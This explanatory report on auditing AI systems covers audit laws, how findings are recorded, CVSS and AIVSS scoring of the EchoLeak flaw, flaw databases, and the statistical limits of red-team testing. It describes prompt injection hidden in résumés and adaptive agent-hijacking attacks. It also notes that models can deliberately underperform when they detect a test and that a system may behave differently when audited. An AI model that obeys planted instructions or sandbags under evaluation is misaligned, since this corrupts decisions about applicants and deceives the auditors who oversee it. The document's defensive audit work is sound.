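Defenders of compliance audits can reply that even a modest promise is more useful when someone checks it. A developer can publish a safety framework without following it, and outsiders usually have no way to find out. Under the Illinois law, a developer that breaks its framework commits a violation, and an auditor with access to unredacted documents has to describe any material deviation. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Critics could then compare the old and new versions, which they could not do if the developer had kept the framework private.

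This reply is convincing for promises about process, such as sending a notice or reviewing a model before release, because records can show whether the step took place. It is less convincing for results. An auditor can confirm that a developer carried out a promised risk assessment, but the assessment may still have been poor.

Jin and colleagues would keep standards, but they recommend that each one say who must do what, which tests are required at a minimum, and which intermediate steps an organisation must document. They also want people other than a standard's intended users to help write it, because users tend to prefer flexibility. These people could include defence lawyers for DNA software and job applicants for the screener. Applicants would probably object to a promise that applied only "where practicable".

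### Who is fit to audit

Better criteria help little unless auditors are competent and independent enough to apply them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, argues in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise than purely internal reviews. But it also notes that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to build, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most.

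Business groups have used a similar point to oppose regulating auditors. At a hearing on the bill to create California's register, reported by the news service Citizen Portal, the state's Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because there were no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors. It warned that the register would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust. A supporter compared AI auditors to financial auditors, without whom, he said, businesses would not work.

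The Chamber had a point about competence. To register, an auditor must describe its services, list any certifications, and explain its procedures and the basis for its claims about them, but the law doesn't require it to pass an exam. It must assign people with the necessary skills to each audit, but the state would probably learn of a failure to do so only if someone complained. The state must also declare that registration is not an endorsement. Still, the lack of agreed standards is a weak reason not to have a register, because one with a complaints process would help the state identify bad auditors while standards develop.

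Under the Illinois law, licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the independence rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Accountants have long experience of testing controls, so they are well qualified to work out what three missing notices imply, but few know how to test whether a language model could help someone build a weapon. The law therefore requires the audit firm to have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models.

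But these experts are scarce, and many have presumably worked for the companies that need audits. California bars people from auditing a matter in which they had a significant role as an employee during the previous 12 months, and forbids auditors to check their own work. It also forbids them to take a job with the audited company while the audit is under way, a ban that an earlier version of the bill would have extended for a year afterwards. An auditor could therefore still go easy on a company in the hope of working there later. Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. Under both states' laws and the Digital Services Act, the company can still choose and pay its auditor, and can hire a different one next time.

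Internal auditors can often see more than outsiders but are less independent. As a compromise, Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI developers have a chief audit executive who reports directly to the board and brings in outside specialists. They also point out that the results of tests on a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, while findings about governance stay valid longest. By their figures, developers release major models roughly every 110 days, so about three releases could pass between annual audits. A yearly audit is therefore better suited to checking who can approve a release than to checking how the latest model behaves.

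A regulator could test auditors' competence directly by repeating some of their work, as the New York State Comptroller's staff did when they re-examined companies that the city had already reviewed under Local Law 144. It could do this only if the auditors had been allowed to keep their evidence.

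## How findings are recorded and graded

People who weren't at the audit must be able to understand a finding, repeat the test and decide how serious the problem is. Auditors of public programmes have a standard structure for recording findings, but it needs some additions for AI systems.

### The elements of a finding

Under the standards of the US Government Accountability Office, a finding has four elements: the criterion, the condition (what the auditor observed), the cause of the gap between them, and the gap's actual or possible effect. Auditors usually add a recommendation, which should address the cause.

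Keeping these elements separate makes it harder for an auditor to claim more than the evidence supports. A low impact ratio is a condition. The claim that the hypothetical résumé screener penalises mothers is about cause and needs its own evidence, such as scores for résumés that are identical except for a parental leave gap. Until that evidence is available, the auditor should record the cause as unknown.

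Besides the standard elements, the record of a finding about an AI system must identify the versions and settings that the auditor tested, because the system, unlike an unsigned invoice, may have changed by the next month. The record should also state how the auditor accessed the system, since a company may filter what users type on its website but not what other software sends to the same model.

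The record needs the period the data covers if a result comes from past decisions, and the number of trials if it comes from tests. In both cases it also needs a measure of uncertainty. The auditor should note where the evidence is, who is responsible for the finding (its owner) and what has happened to it (its status). Many of New York City's published hiring audits didn't even give the job or the date the tool was first used.

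### Three records for the invented screener

The table records three findings about the screener from the earlier examples. The version numbers, owners and other new details are also invented.

| | Bias | Vulnerability | Missing notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Impact ratio of at least 0.80 | Company policy: no text from an applicant may alter the scoring instructions | Employer emails the standard notice at least ten business days before scoring |
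| Condition | Ratio of 0.77: 23% of women advanced, against 30% of men | In 6 of 200 attempts, planted text moved a weak résumé above a stronger one | 3 of 60 applicants got no notice |
| Cause | Unknown | Filter misses some wordings, and the model follows them | Applications from one job board don't trigger the email |
| Effect | 56 fewer women advanced than at the men's rate | Weak applicants could displace stronger ones | 90 applicants got no notice |
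| Recommendation | Compare rates for each opening, then test the effect of employment gaps | Improve the filter and limit what résumé text can influence | Trigger the email when an application arrives from the job board |
| Versions | Assistant 3.2, model release A | Assistant 3.3, model release B | Recruitment software 8.1 |
| Settings | Prompt 12, threshold 70 | Prompt 14, threshold 70, filter on | Ten-day wait before scoring |
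| Access route | Employer's decision records | Upload form of a test copy | Mail log and list of scored applications |
| Period or trials | January to June, 1,800 applicants | 200 attempts in August | January to June, random sample from 1,800 applicants |
| Uncertainty (95%) | Ratio of 0.65 to 0.90 | Success rate of 1.4% to 6.4% | 1.7% to 13.7% without a notice, before the cause was known |
| Evidence | Decision data and analysis code | Attack texts and outputs, in a restricted folder | Sample list and extract from the mail log |
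| Owner | Employer's head of recruitment | Software company's head of security | Employer's HR systems manager |
| Status | Open, cause under investigation | Open, fix in development | Fixed, awaiting retest |

The number of trials matters when someone claims to have fixed the problem. If the software company improved the filter and 2 of 200 new attempts succeeded, the rate would have fallen from 3% to 1%, but a two-proportion test gives a z of only about 1.4, so chance could explain the difference. Nobody could have made this comparison if the first auditor had written only that planted text "sometimes works".

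The missing notices have little to do with the language model, because the fault lies in the recruitment software. An auditor using a form built only for model failures would have nowhere to record them.

### How each field grades severity

Fairness auditors have thresholds and significance tests but no agreed scale of severity. Ratios of 0.77 and 0.40 both fail the four-fifths rule, though the second is far worse. A significance test can't rank them either, because its result depends on the sample size. The auditor can report how many more women would have advanced at the men's rate, here 56, but this number grows with the number of applicants and doesn't measure the harm to each woman, which is greater for losing a job interview than for missing an advertisement.

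Compliance auditors grade findings in broad categories. Auditors who certify management systems call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. It is major if it casts doubt on whether the system can achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. The missing notices would probably be minor, because the fault affected only one job board. If the auditor had found no common cause, the missing notices might be evidence of a general failure of the control, which would be major. Auditors who give an overall opinion make a similar judgement when they choose between a qualified and an adverse opinion.

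Security has the most detailed scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The employer could have a failed fairness ratio, a security score of 5.3 and a minor compliance nonconformity, with no common scale for comparing their severity.

### CVE identifiers

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program assigns identifiers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. An identifier such as CVE-2025-32711 contains a year and a serial number. The program authorises software companies, researchers and others, known as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign identifiers.

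Microsoft, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, a flaw in its AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the flaw as a form of command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers. The entry's affected-version field contains only a dash, so outsiders can't use the entry to work out which model or settings had the flaw.

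An identifier also doesn't show how urgent a flaw is. Ray Carney of the security company Tenable made this point at a CVE Program forum on AI-assisted discovery in July (CVE Program, 2026). He said that to set priorities, organisations also need to know whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they could reach it in the organisation's own systems.

### Computing the score for EchoLeak

CVSS comes from FIRST, an international association of security response teams. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score reflects a vulnerability's lasting characteristics and assumes a reasonable worst case. An assessor rates eight metrics, and the specification assigns a number to most of the ratings. Microsoft rated EchoLeak as follows.

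| Metric | Question | Microsoft's rating | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where can an attacker strike from? | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Does success need special conditions? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | Does the attacker need an account? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Must a victim do something? | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Can the harm spread beyond the flawed component's own security boundary? | Changed (yes) | Selects the formula |
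| Confidentiality | How much secret information leaks? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | How much can the attacker alter? | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability | How much service is lost? | None | 0 |

The first step combines the three kinds of damage into an impact sub-score:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Because the scope is "changed", the impact score is:

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.72

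The exploitability score measures how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

For a changed scope, the assessor adds the two scores, multiplies the sum by 1.08, caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place:

1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) ≈ 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3

Scores from 9.0 to 10.0 are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 Low. Microsoft's score therefore made EchoLeak Critical. But the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the standards agency NIST runs, scored the same flaw at 7.5, or High. NVD's analysts judged that the scope was unchanged and that an attacker could not alter anything. Scope accounts for more of the difference, since changing that rating alone would have raised NVD's score to 8.6.

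Microsoft also rated circumstances that change over time, reporting that exploit code was unproven and that an official fix was available. Under FIRST's formula, these ratings lower the score to 9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95, or 8.1 after rounding up. EchoLeak's score can therefore be 9.3, 8.1 or 7.5, so anyone who cites a CVSS score should say who assigned it and which ratings it includes.

GCVE's entry includes a forecast of the chance of exploitation, which none of these scores measures. In November 2026 the forecast was about 7%, higher than for roughly 94% of vulnerabilities. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in June 2025.

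### What the score leaves out for AI

CVSS has no field for an attack's success rate. For example, anyone can upload a résumé to the screener, and text planted in it can alter a candidate's score but can't reveal data or stop the service. If an assessor rates the integrity damage as low and the scope as unchanged, the vulnerability's CVSS score is 5.3, regardless of how often the attack works.

The CVSS metric closest to a success rate is attack complexity, which FIRST's specification rates as low when an attacker can expect repeatable success. An assessor could argue that 6 successes in 200 attempts aren't repeatable and choose "high", which would lower the score to 3.7. If the same six texts work every time, though, "low" fits better, because anyone could copy one and succeed. Because the metric has only these two ratings, the record should include the measured success rate as well as the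 score.

The base score also has no metric for autonomy. Planted text might waste a few minutes if a recruiter reads every résumé before deciding, but it can make a stronger applicant miss out on an interview if the screener rejects people by itself. An assessor could reflect some of this difference with a higher integrity rating, but another assessor might rate it differently.

CVSS can't grade harmful output that doesn't involve a security breach. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that a CVE record should exist only if the flaw affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a hiring screener marked applicants down for parental leave, the flaw would score 0.0 however many people it harmed, because no attacker would have read, altered or blocked anything.

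Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, raise a similar problem because their main harm may be dangerous advice rather than a data breach. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a separate scale for them. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the scale rates how much capability a jailbreak gives the user, how broadly it works and how easy it is to deploy. The scale suits dangerous advice better than CVSS does, but it would not help auditors grade a biased hiring score.

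### OWASP's proposal for AI agents

The security foundation OWASP has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that would adjust CVSS for AI agents, on the premise that an agent's abilities can make an ordinary flaw worse. In OWASP's example, a database flaw scores 8.0 in a passive reporting tool but could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor.

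The assessor rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. They include whether the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, how much its behaviour varies, whether outsiders can trace its decisions, and whether it can change itself. The formula is:

AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T] × M

Here B is the CVSS base score and F is the sum of the ten factors. T reflects how far attackers have developed the exploit, from 0.5 for a theoretical flaw to 1 for one under active attack, with a default of 0.97. M reflects existing protections, from 1 for weak or no protections to 0.67 for strong ones.

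Suppose the screener's vulnerability had a base score of 6.9. The assessor gives 1 for autonomy, 1 for variable behaviour, 0.5 for the use of natural language and 0.5 for decisions that are hard to trace, so F is 3. With the default T and weak protections, the result is:

[6.9 + 3.1 × 0.3 × 0.97] × 1 ≈ 7.8

The flaw would move from Medium to High. When the agent's abilities account for most of a score, OWASP advises the owner to restrict the agent, for example by adding human approval, rather than rely on a patch.

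Under the formula, the same flaw would score 5.2 with strong protections, which is below its CVSS score, even though OWASP describes CVSS as the floor. No flaw with strong protections could score above 6.7, so none could be High or Critical. If an agent has a factor sum of 9 and weak protections, a minor flaw with a base score of 2.0 scores 9.0. For a very capable agent, the score may therefore barely distinguish minor flaws from serious ones.

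OWASP warns users not to average scores, because the difference between 5 and 6 may not equal the difference between 9 and 10. But the formula adds and multiplies such scores. OWASP calls the 0.67 a provisional figure that the project's contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

AIVSS requires a CVSS 4.0 base score, so an assessor can't enter EchoLeak's 9.3, which is a CVSS 3.1 score. It also doesn't solve the problem of harmful output, since it starts from a CVSS score. The project released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). In mid-2026, the security vendor Spektion (2026) still listed 0.8 as the current version and described AIVSS as early-stage. For now, an auditor could use the ten factors as a checklist for describing an agent, but shouldn't put much weight on the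 final number.

### More reports than people can check

AI tools are helping people find vulnerabilities faster, mostly in conventional software, and this strains the records that AI auditors also depend on. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 CVE records published from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October.

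AI is probably a major reason, but the records can't show how much it contributed. Only 2,290 of the records from 2026 list an AI system as the finder, and most records list no tool.

The share of records rated High or Critical also rose, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. New tools may be uncovering serious flaws that people had missed for years, or scores may be inflated. At the CVE forum, Erick Galinkin of the chipmaker NVIDIA warned that AI-assisted reports can exaggerate severity, particularly when someone asks a model for a score without having it work through the criteria. Lbath and colleagues found that records crediting an AI system had about the same share of High and Critical ratings as other records from the same organisations. This is some evidence against inflation by AI, but people may have used AI on many of the other records too.

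NIST can no longer enrich every CVE record, which involves analysing the record and adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). The agency enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there," as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

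Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritised three groups of flaws for analysis: those that attackers are known to have exploited, those affecting US federal systems, and those in critical software (eSecurity Planet, *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*, 2026). NIST still lists the rest, along with its backlog of records from before March 2026, but hasn't scheduled them for analysis. A flaw in a hiring product that only private employers use would probably wait, though anyone can ask NIST to analyse a particular record.

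NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the organisation that submitted the record has already provided one. EchoLeak's second score showed that a reasonable assessor could rate the flaw High rather than Critical, but newer records will more often have only one score, sometimes from the company whose product is at fault.

Participants at the CVE forum identified triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, as the main bottleneck. Some received ten times as many reports as before, including duplicates and descriptions of files that didn't exist. They could no longer spot a bad report by its poor writing, because AI produces polished text even when the finding is wrong. But participants also used AI to reproduce flaws and draft records. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the growing number of CVEs isn't a catastrophe, since only a small fraction need urgent action.

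The quality of a report seems to affect whether anyone acts on it. In the programmes Lbath and colleagues examined, software maintainers fixed 5% to 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those in selected reports. The programmes also differed in their targets and in how serious the flaws were, so how the flaws were reported may explain only part of the gap.

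The CVE Program has responded with a trial in which companies that develop the most advanced AI models could become CNAs for vulnerabilities they discover in other organisations' products. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires a company to provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, and check for duplicates before assigning an identifier. The company can't assign one if the product's supplier is itself a CNA. If the supplier isn't, the company must tell the supplier that it can choose another CNA, and may publish the record after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so.

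The program will review the trial when its six months end. The checks address the main complaints from the forum, but three days gives a volunteer maintainer little time to respond. The trial concerns who may issue CVE records, so it won't by itself add fields for a prompt, a threshold or an attack success rate.

### FLARE-AI and the single report

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system may have to report it several times. If the security auditor's planted text works because of a weakness in the rented language model, the employer, the software company, the model's owner and other customers who use the same model all need to know. *Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several fields, argues for standard reports and a shared way to distribute them, partly because many jailbreaks work on models from more than one company.

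In 2026, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a form for reporting AI flaws. They surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 fields (one of OpenAI's) to 53 (the form for MITRE's ATLAS). Only three let people report anonymously, and only two asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what to handle first.

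The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI is meant to suit both groups. It has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and follow-up questions appear only when earlier answers make them relevant. One of the first questions is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

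The reporter can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected system and produces a file that other software can process. It doesn't keep a central copy of the report.

FLARE-AI should save time for people filing reports, and several organisations, including Hugging Face, have committed to receiving them. But the researchers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Most of the experts came from North America and Europe, and large organisations will find it easier than small ones to connect the reports to their own software. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports for regulators, so an employer can't rely on it to meet a legal duty to report.

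### AVID and the AI Incident Database

Two public databases record problems with AI systems. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) covers weaknesses in models, data and systems, while the AI Incident Database covers events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The table uses a comparison from *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

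| | AVID | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports | 1,366 incidents, from 5,499 reports (March 2026) |
| Main fields | Identifier, description, type of risk, stage of development or use | Title, description, date, alleged deployer, people harmed, system involved |
| Main limitation | Few entries, with long gaps between them | Contributors often leave the optional fields on causes and types of harm blank |

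Unlike the CVE list, AVID accepts fairness and performance problems as well as security flaws. One entry from 2025 concerns a model that labels text as positive or negative. The model rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. The entry names the model and classifies the problem as group bias. But it describes the bias only in words, so a reader can't judge how large the bias is or check whether a later version of the model is better.

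AVID's 40 vulnerabilities all date from 2022 and 2023, and only two of its reports are from 2025. These low numbers reflect how little people contribute, so they don't show that AI flaws are rare. The AI Incident Database is much larger, but its report count partly measures how much attention incidents get, since each incident has about four reports on average. It is a good source of examples of harm but less useful for working out why systems fail, because contributors often skip the fields on causes.

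The three findings about the screener would be recorded in different places. The planted-text vulnerability might qualify for a CVE record because it lets an attacker alter scores. The bias finding could go into AVID, or into the AI Incident Database if someone alleged that the screener had harmed applicants. The missing notices don't fit well in any of these databases, so they would probably stay in the employer's own files and the auditor's report.

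### One record or several

A single shared record would help auditors see when different audits have found the same problem. Suppose a fairness auditor finds a low impact ratio for women, and a security auditor finds that planted text can raise scores. If men plant such text more often than women, the vulnerability may explain part of the gap, but two teams that keep separate files might never notice the connection. Separate forms also make people enter the same facts repeatedly, and someone who tires of this may report the problem to only one of the affected companies.

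The arguments for separate records mostly concern detail and secrecy. The software company needs the exact planted text to fix the vulnerability, but an applicant could misuse it. The security team doesn't need to see fairness data, which may reveal people's race or sex. A central store of unfixed flaws would also be a valuable target for attackers. If one form included every field any auditor wanted, many people would leave most of it blank, as contributors to the AI Incident Database already do.

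A short common record with restricted attachments would probably work best. All three sample records need a criterion, condition, versions, dates, owner and status, and the employer could keep these in one list under one set of identifiers. The attack texts, the applicants' data and the mail log could stay in separate files with their own access rules. If a finding also has a CVE identifier or an AVID entry, the common record can link to that entry or identifier.

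An employer should keep each field's own severity grade, at least until someone develops a tested way to compare the grades, and state in plain words how many people the problem affected, what they lost and whether it is still happening. Converting every grade to "high", "medium" or "low" would hide value judgements, such as how many missing notices are as bad as one unfair rejection.

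## What an audit result proves about the system in use

An auditor observes some of what a system does, usually in one version and over a limited period, and infers the rest. The inference depends on how the auditor chose the cases and on whether the tested system is the one people use.

### One failure and a clean result

Suppose the software company behind the invented résumé screener rebuilds its filter for hidden text, and the auditor's next 200 attempts to raise a score with planted text all fail. A single success would have proved that the flaw still existed, provided the auditor could repeat it and rule out other explanations. The 200 failures only put an upper limit on how often such attacks are likely to succeed, so the flaw could still exist.

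To find the limit, let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and assume that p is the same every time and that the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

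p ≈ 3/n

If an auditor tries 200 times to trigger a flaw and every attempt fails, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. If it were 0.1%, the auditor would get this clean result 82% of the time, so a test of this size can't reliably distinguish a rare flaw from no flaw.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that a tester would need about three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs. Deployed language models can receive billions of queries a day, far more than any test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates each test query's probability of producing a harmful answer, even if it has not yet produced one, and extrapolates from the highest probabilities. When the paper used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were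 within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source.

A failure proves that a flaw exists, but a clean result can be better evidence that the flaw is uncommon. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5% in a test with 520 prompts. A clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one. Exactly one failure is about 7 times as likely, so it also favours the lower rate, but less strongly.

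In a compliance audit, one missing notice proves that the control failed at least once. A fairness audit looks for a gap in selection rates between whole groups, so the rejection of one woman cannot show whether the system is biased.

### When the limit is wrong

The 3/n limit is too low if the attempts resemble one another. Kaur gives an approximate correction, which divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each text and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the auditor wrote 20 basic texts and made ten versions of each, a correlation of 0.1 means the 200 attempts count as about 105 independent ones, and the limit rises to 2.8%. If all ten versions of a text always succeed or fail together, the attempts count as only 20, and the limit is 14%.

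Audit results are further off when attackers adapt. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government centre CAISI, describes tests on agents that used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that they had not used to develop it. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The model is old, so these rates don't describe current models, but a clean result against old attacks still doesn't limit how often new attacks can succeed.

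The remedy is to give testers time to adapt, and to check that they could have found the flaw if it existed. The software company could give them a copy of the screener with the filter switched off, without telling them which copy it was. Kaur uses invented rates to show why this check matters. If a team breaks into 90% of flawed systems and appears to break into 10% of sound ones, a failed campaign lowers the odds of a flaw by a factor of nine. If the rates were 90% and 85%, the factor would be only 1.5. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the team made 100 attempts, because each attempt built on the last.

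The sample also has to resemble the inputs the system will receive. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study of about 200,000 real résumés, in which around 1% contained hidden prompt injections. According to *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), more than 90% of real injections are hidden lists of skills or invented experience, with no instructions. An auditor who planted only instructions could report 200 attempts without a successful injection and still not have tested the most common attack.

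A clean result on separate steps is also much stronger evidence about the whole task if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning than if the agent keeps its progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must complete four steps in order, for example to set up its own infrastructure. An auditor starts the agent at each step ten times, and it fails every time. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, they support the same limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the auditor's prepared starting points. The audit does not test this assumption.

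### Whether the auditor tested the right system

Limited access can leave part of the system out of the audit. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics that covered only one product because the auditors could not get access to other tools. At the drug company AstraZeneca, outside partners supplied training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine. By contrast, an international audit programme for medical devices gives regulators full access. An employer can negotiate audit rights before it buys a screener, and the auditor can list whatever it could not access.

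Even with full access, the auditor may test a version or setting that nobody uses. In the sample records for the screener, the fairness auditor examined version 3.2, while the security auditor attacked a copy of version 3.3 that used a different release of the language model. Neither result automatically applies to the other version. The live system might also use a different threshold from the one tested, or someone might have switched off a filter.

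*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "deployment integrity gap" for the possibility that a company submits one model for audit and runs another. To close this gap, the company could keep a signed log of every model the live system loads, or use hardware that reports which software is running. The invented software company can't inspect the model it rents, so it would need the owner's cooperation. As a weaker check, the auditor could send the same test résumés to the audited copy and the live system and compare the scores.

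The system may change after the audit. Davis and colleagues report that the Argentine company Belo lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. An employer in that position might have to switch models quickly, and its audit would then describe a screener it no longer uses. User behavior can change too. *ResumeShield* cites a study which found that hidden injections had become more common over one to two years, so an attack rate from an old audit could be too low even if the software had stayed the same. Employers can require suppliers to announce updates, and auditors can list the changes that would invalidate their conclusions.

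### Failures between components

A system can fail even when every component passes its own test. Suppose the program that extracts text from résumés scrambles pages with two columns. The language model would correctly give the scrambled text a low score, and the threshold would correctly reject it, but a qualified applicant would still lose an interview.

Davis and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as a warning. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had put updated control software into service without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in countering its errors. Aerospace companies normally commission audits of how components work together, and Davis and colleagues reviewed whether AI auditors do the same.

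A literature review screened 4,259 documents, most of them from database searches in November 2024, and kept 58 that treated integration as a central part of an AI audit. About two thirds of the 58 proposed or described an approach rather than applying an existing one. The documents covered 33 qualities, but few of those qualities were specific to integration. Only 10% of the documents assessed whether connected parts were compatible, 9% whether anything necessary was missing, and 7% whether someone had clear authority over decisions. One group of researchers said they had audited systems for classifying melanoma, but they measured only the model's performance.

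Aerospace audits require an independent outside auditor, an established standard, and tests of the whole system when the risk concerns the whole system. The reviewers had selected documents that met the third condition, but most of these described audits without an independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The review covers mainly academic work in English and predates the state audit laws of 2026, so it may have missed good audits inside companies. It is still strong evidence that researchers had not agreed on how to audit integration.

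For the screener, an auditor could submit résumés in many formats through the real upload form and follow each one until it reaches a recruiter or triggers a rejection email. When a result looks wrong, the auditor could compare the original file, the extracted text and the score to find the step that failed.

### When the audited company can influence the test

In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had programmed cars to behave differently during emissions tests than on the road. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that a company could do the same with an AI system. The system might also do it without being told to. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform when they detect a test.

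A simpler way to get a good audit result is to choose the data. An employer could give the fairness auditor only the months with the best results, or leave out jobs with a large gap between groups. One of New York City's published audits relied on randomly generated scores.

An auditor can reduce both risks by drawing the sample from a complete list of decisions and checking that list against a separate record, such as the rejection emails. To test behaviour, the auditor can send realistic applications through the ordinary form at times the company doesn't know, then compare the results with those of the announced test. This works less well if the model recognises artificial résumés, so the auditor should also examine real decisions.

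### Auditing as continuous monitoring

A yearly audit is soon out of date if the system changes every month. At KDD, a data science conference, in August 2026, Vadlamani and colleagues proposed that auditors monitor systems continuously. The auditor would turn each requirement into a measurable constraint, repeatedly estimate the risk that the system was violating it, and intervene when the risk became too high.

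For the screener, the constraint might be an impact ratio of at least 0.80 over the latest 2,000 applications. Each week, the auditor would recalculate the ratio and its confidence interval. An interval entirely above 0.80 would require no action, one that included 0.80 would require more data, and one entirely below it would trigger an investigation.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If an auditor ran an independent test with a 5% false alarm rate every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in 26 weeks would be 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. "Anytime-valid" intervals remain reliable however often someone looks at the data. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses one and finds that it increases the required number of runs only slightly.

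The proposal needs several things that many organisations lack:

- **Measurable constraints.** Fairness has some, such as the four-fifths rule, but much work on safety still relies on people recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it.
- **A way to handle late or missing outcomes.** The employer learns months later whether a new recruit is good at the job, and never learns this about the people it rejected.
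- **Reliable logs.** Each decision has to be linked to the data and the versions of the software that produced it.
- **An agreed response.** Someone has to decide in advance how much risk is too much, and to correct the system quickly, often without retraining the whole model.

Vadlamani and colleagues would count an audit as a success if its results led to a model that passed. This standard could encourage developers to improve the measured ratio without fixing the underlying problem, so auditors would need some tests the developer doesn't see in advance. Someone independent of the employer would also have to set the constraints and interpret the alarms.

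### Proving a property without revealing the model

Companies often refuse access because their models are trade secrets. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can convince an auditor that a statement about a calculation is true without revealing the secret data behind it. Scaramuzza and colleagues built a system for using such proofs in audits. To prove that an approved model produced a particular score, the process would be roughly as follows:

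1. The company converts the model into a long series of additions and multiplications, called a circuit.
2. It gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the circuit and the model's parameters (the numbers that the model learned in training). Any change to them would change the fingerprint.
3. It runs the circuit on an approved input and generates a proof that the calculation was correct.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the fingerprint, the input and the score, without seeing the parameters.

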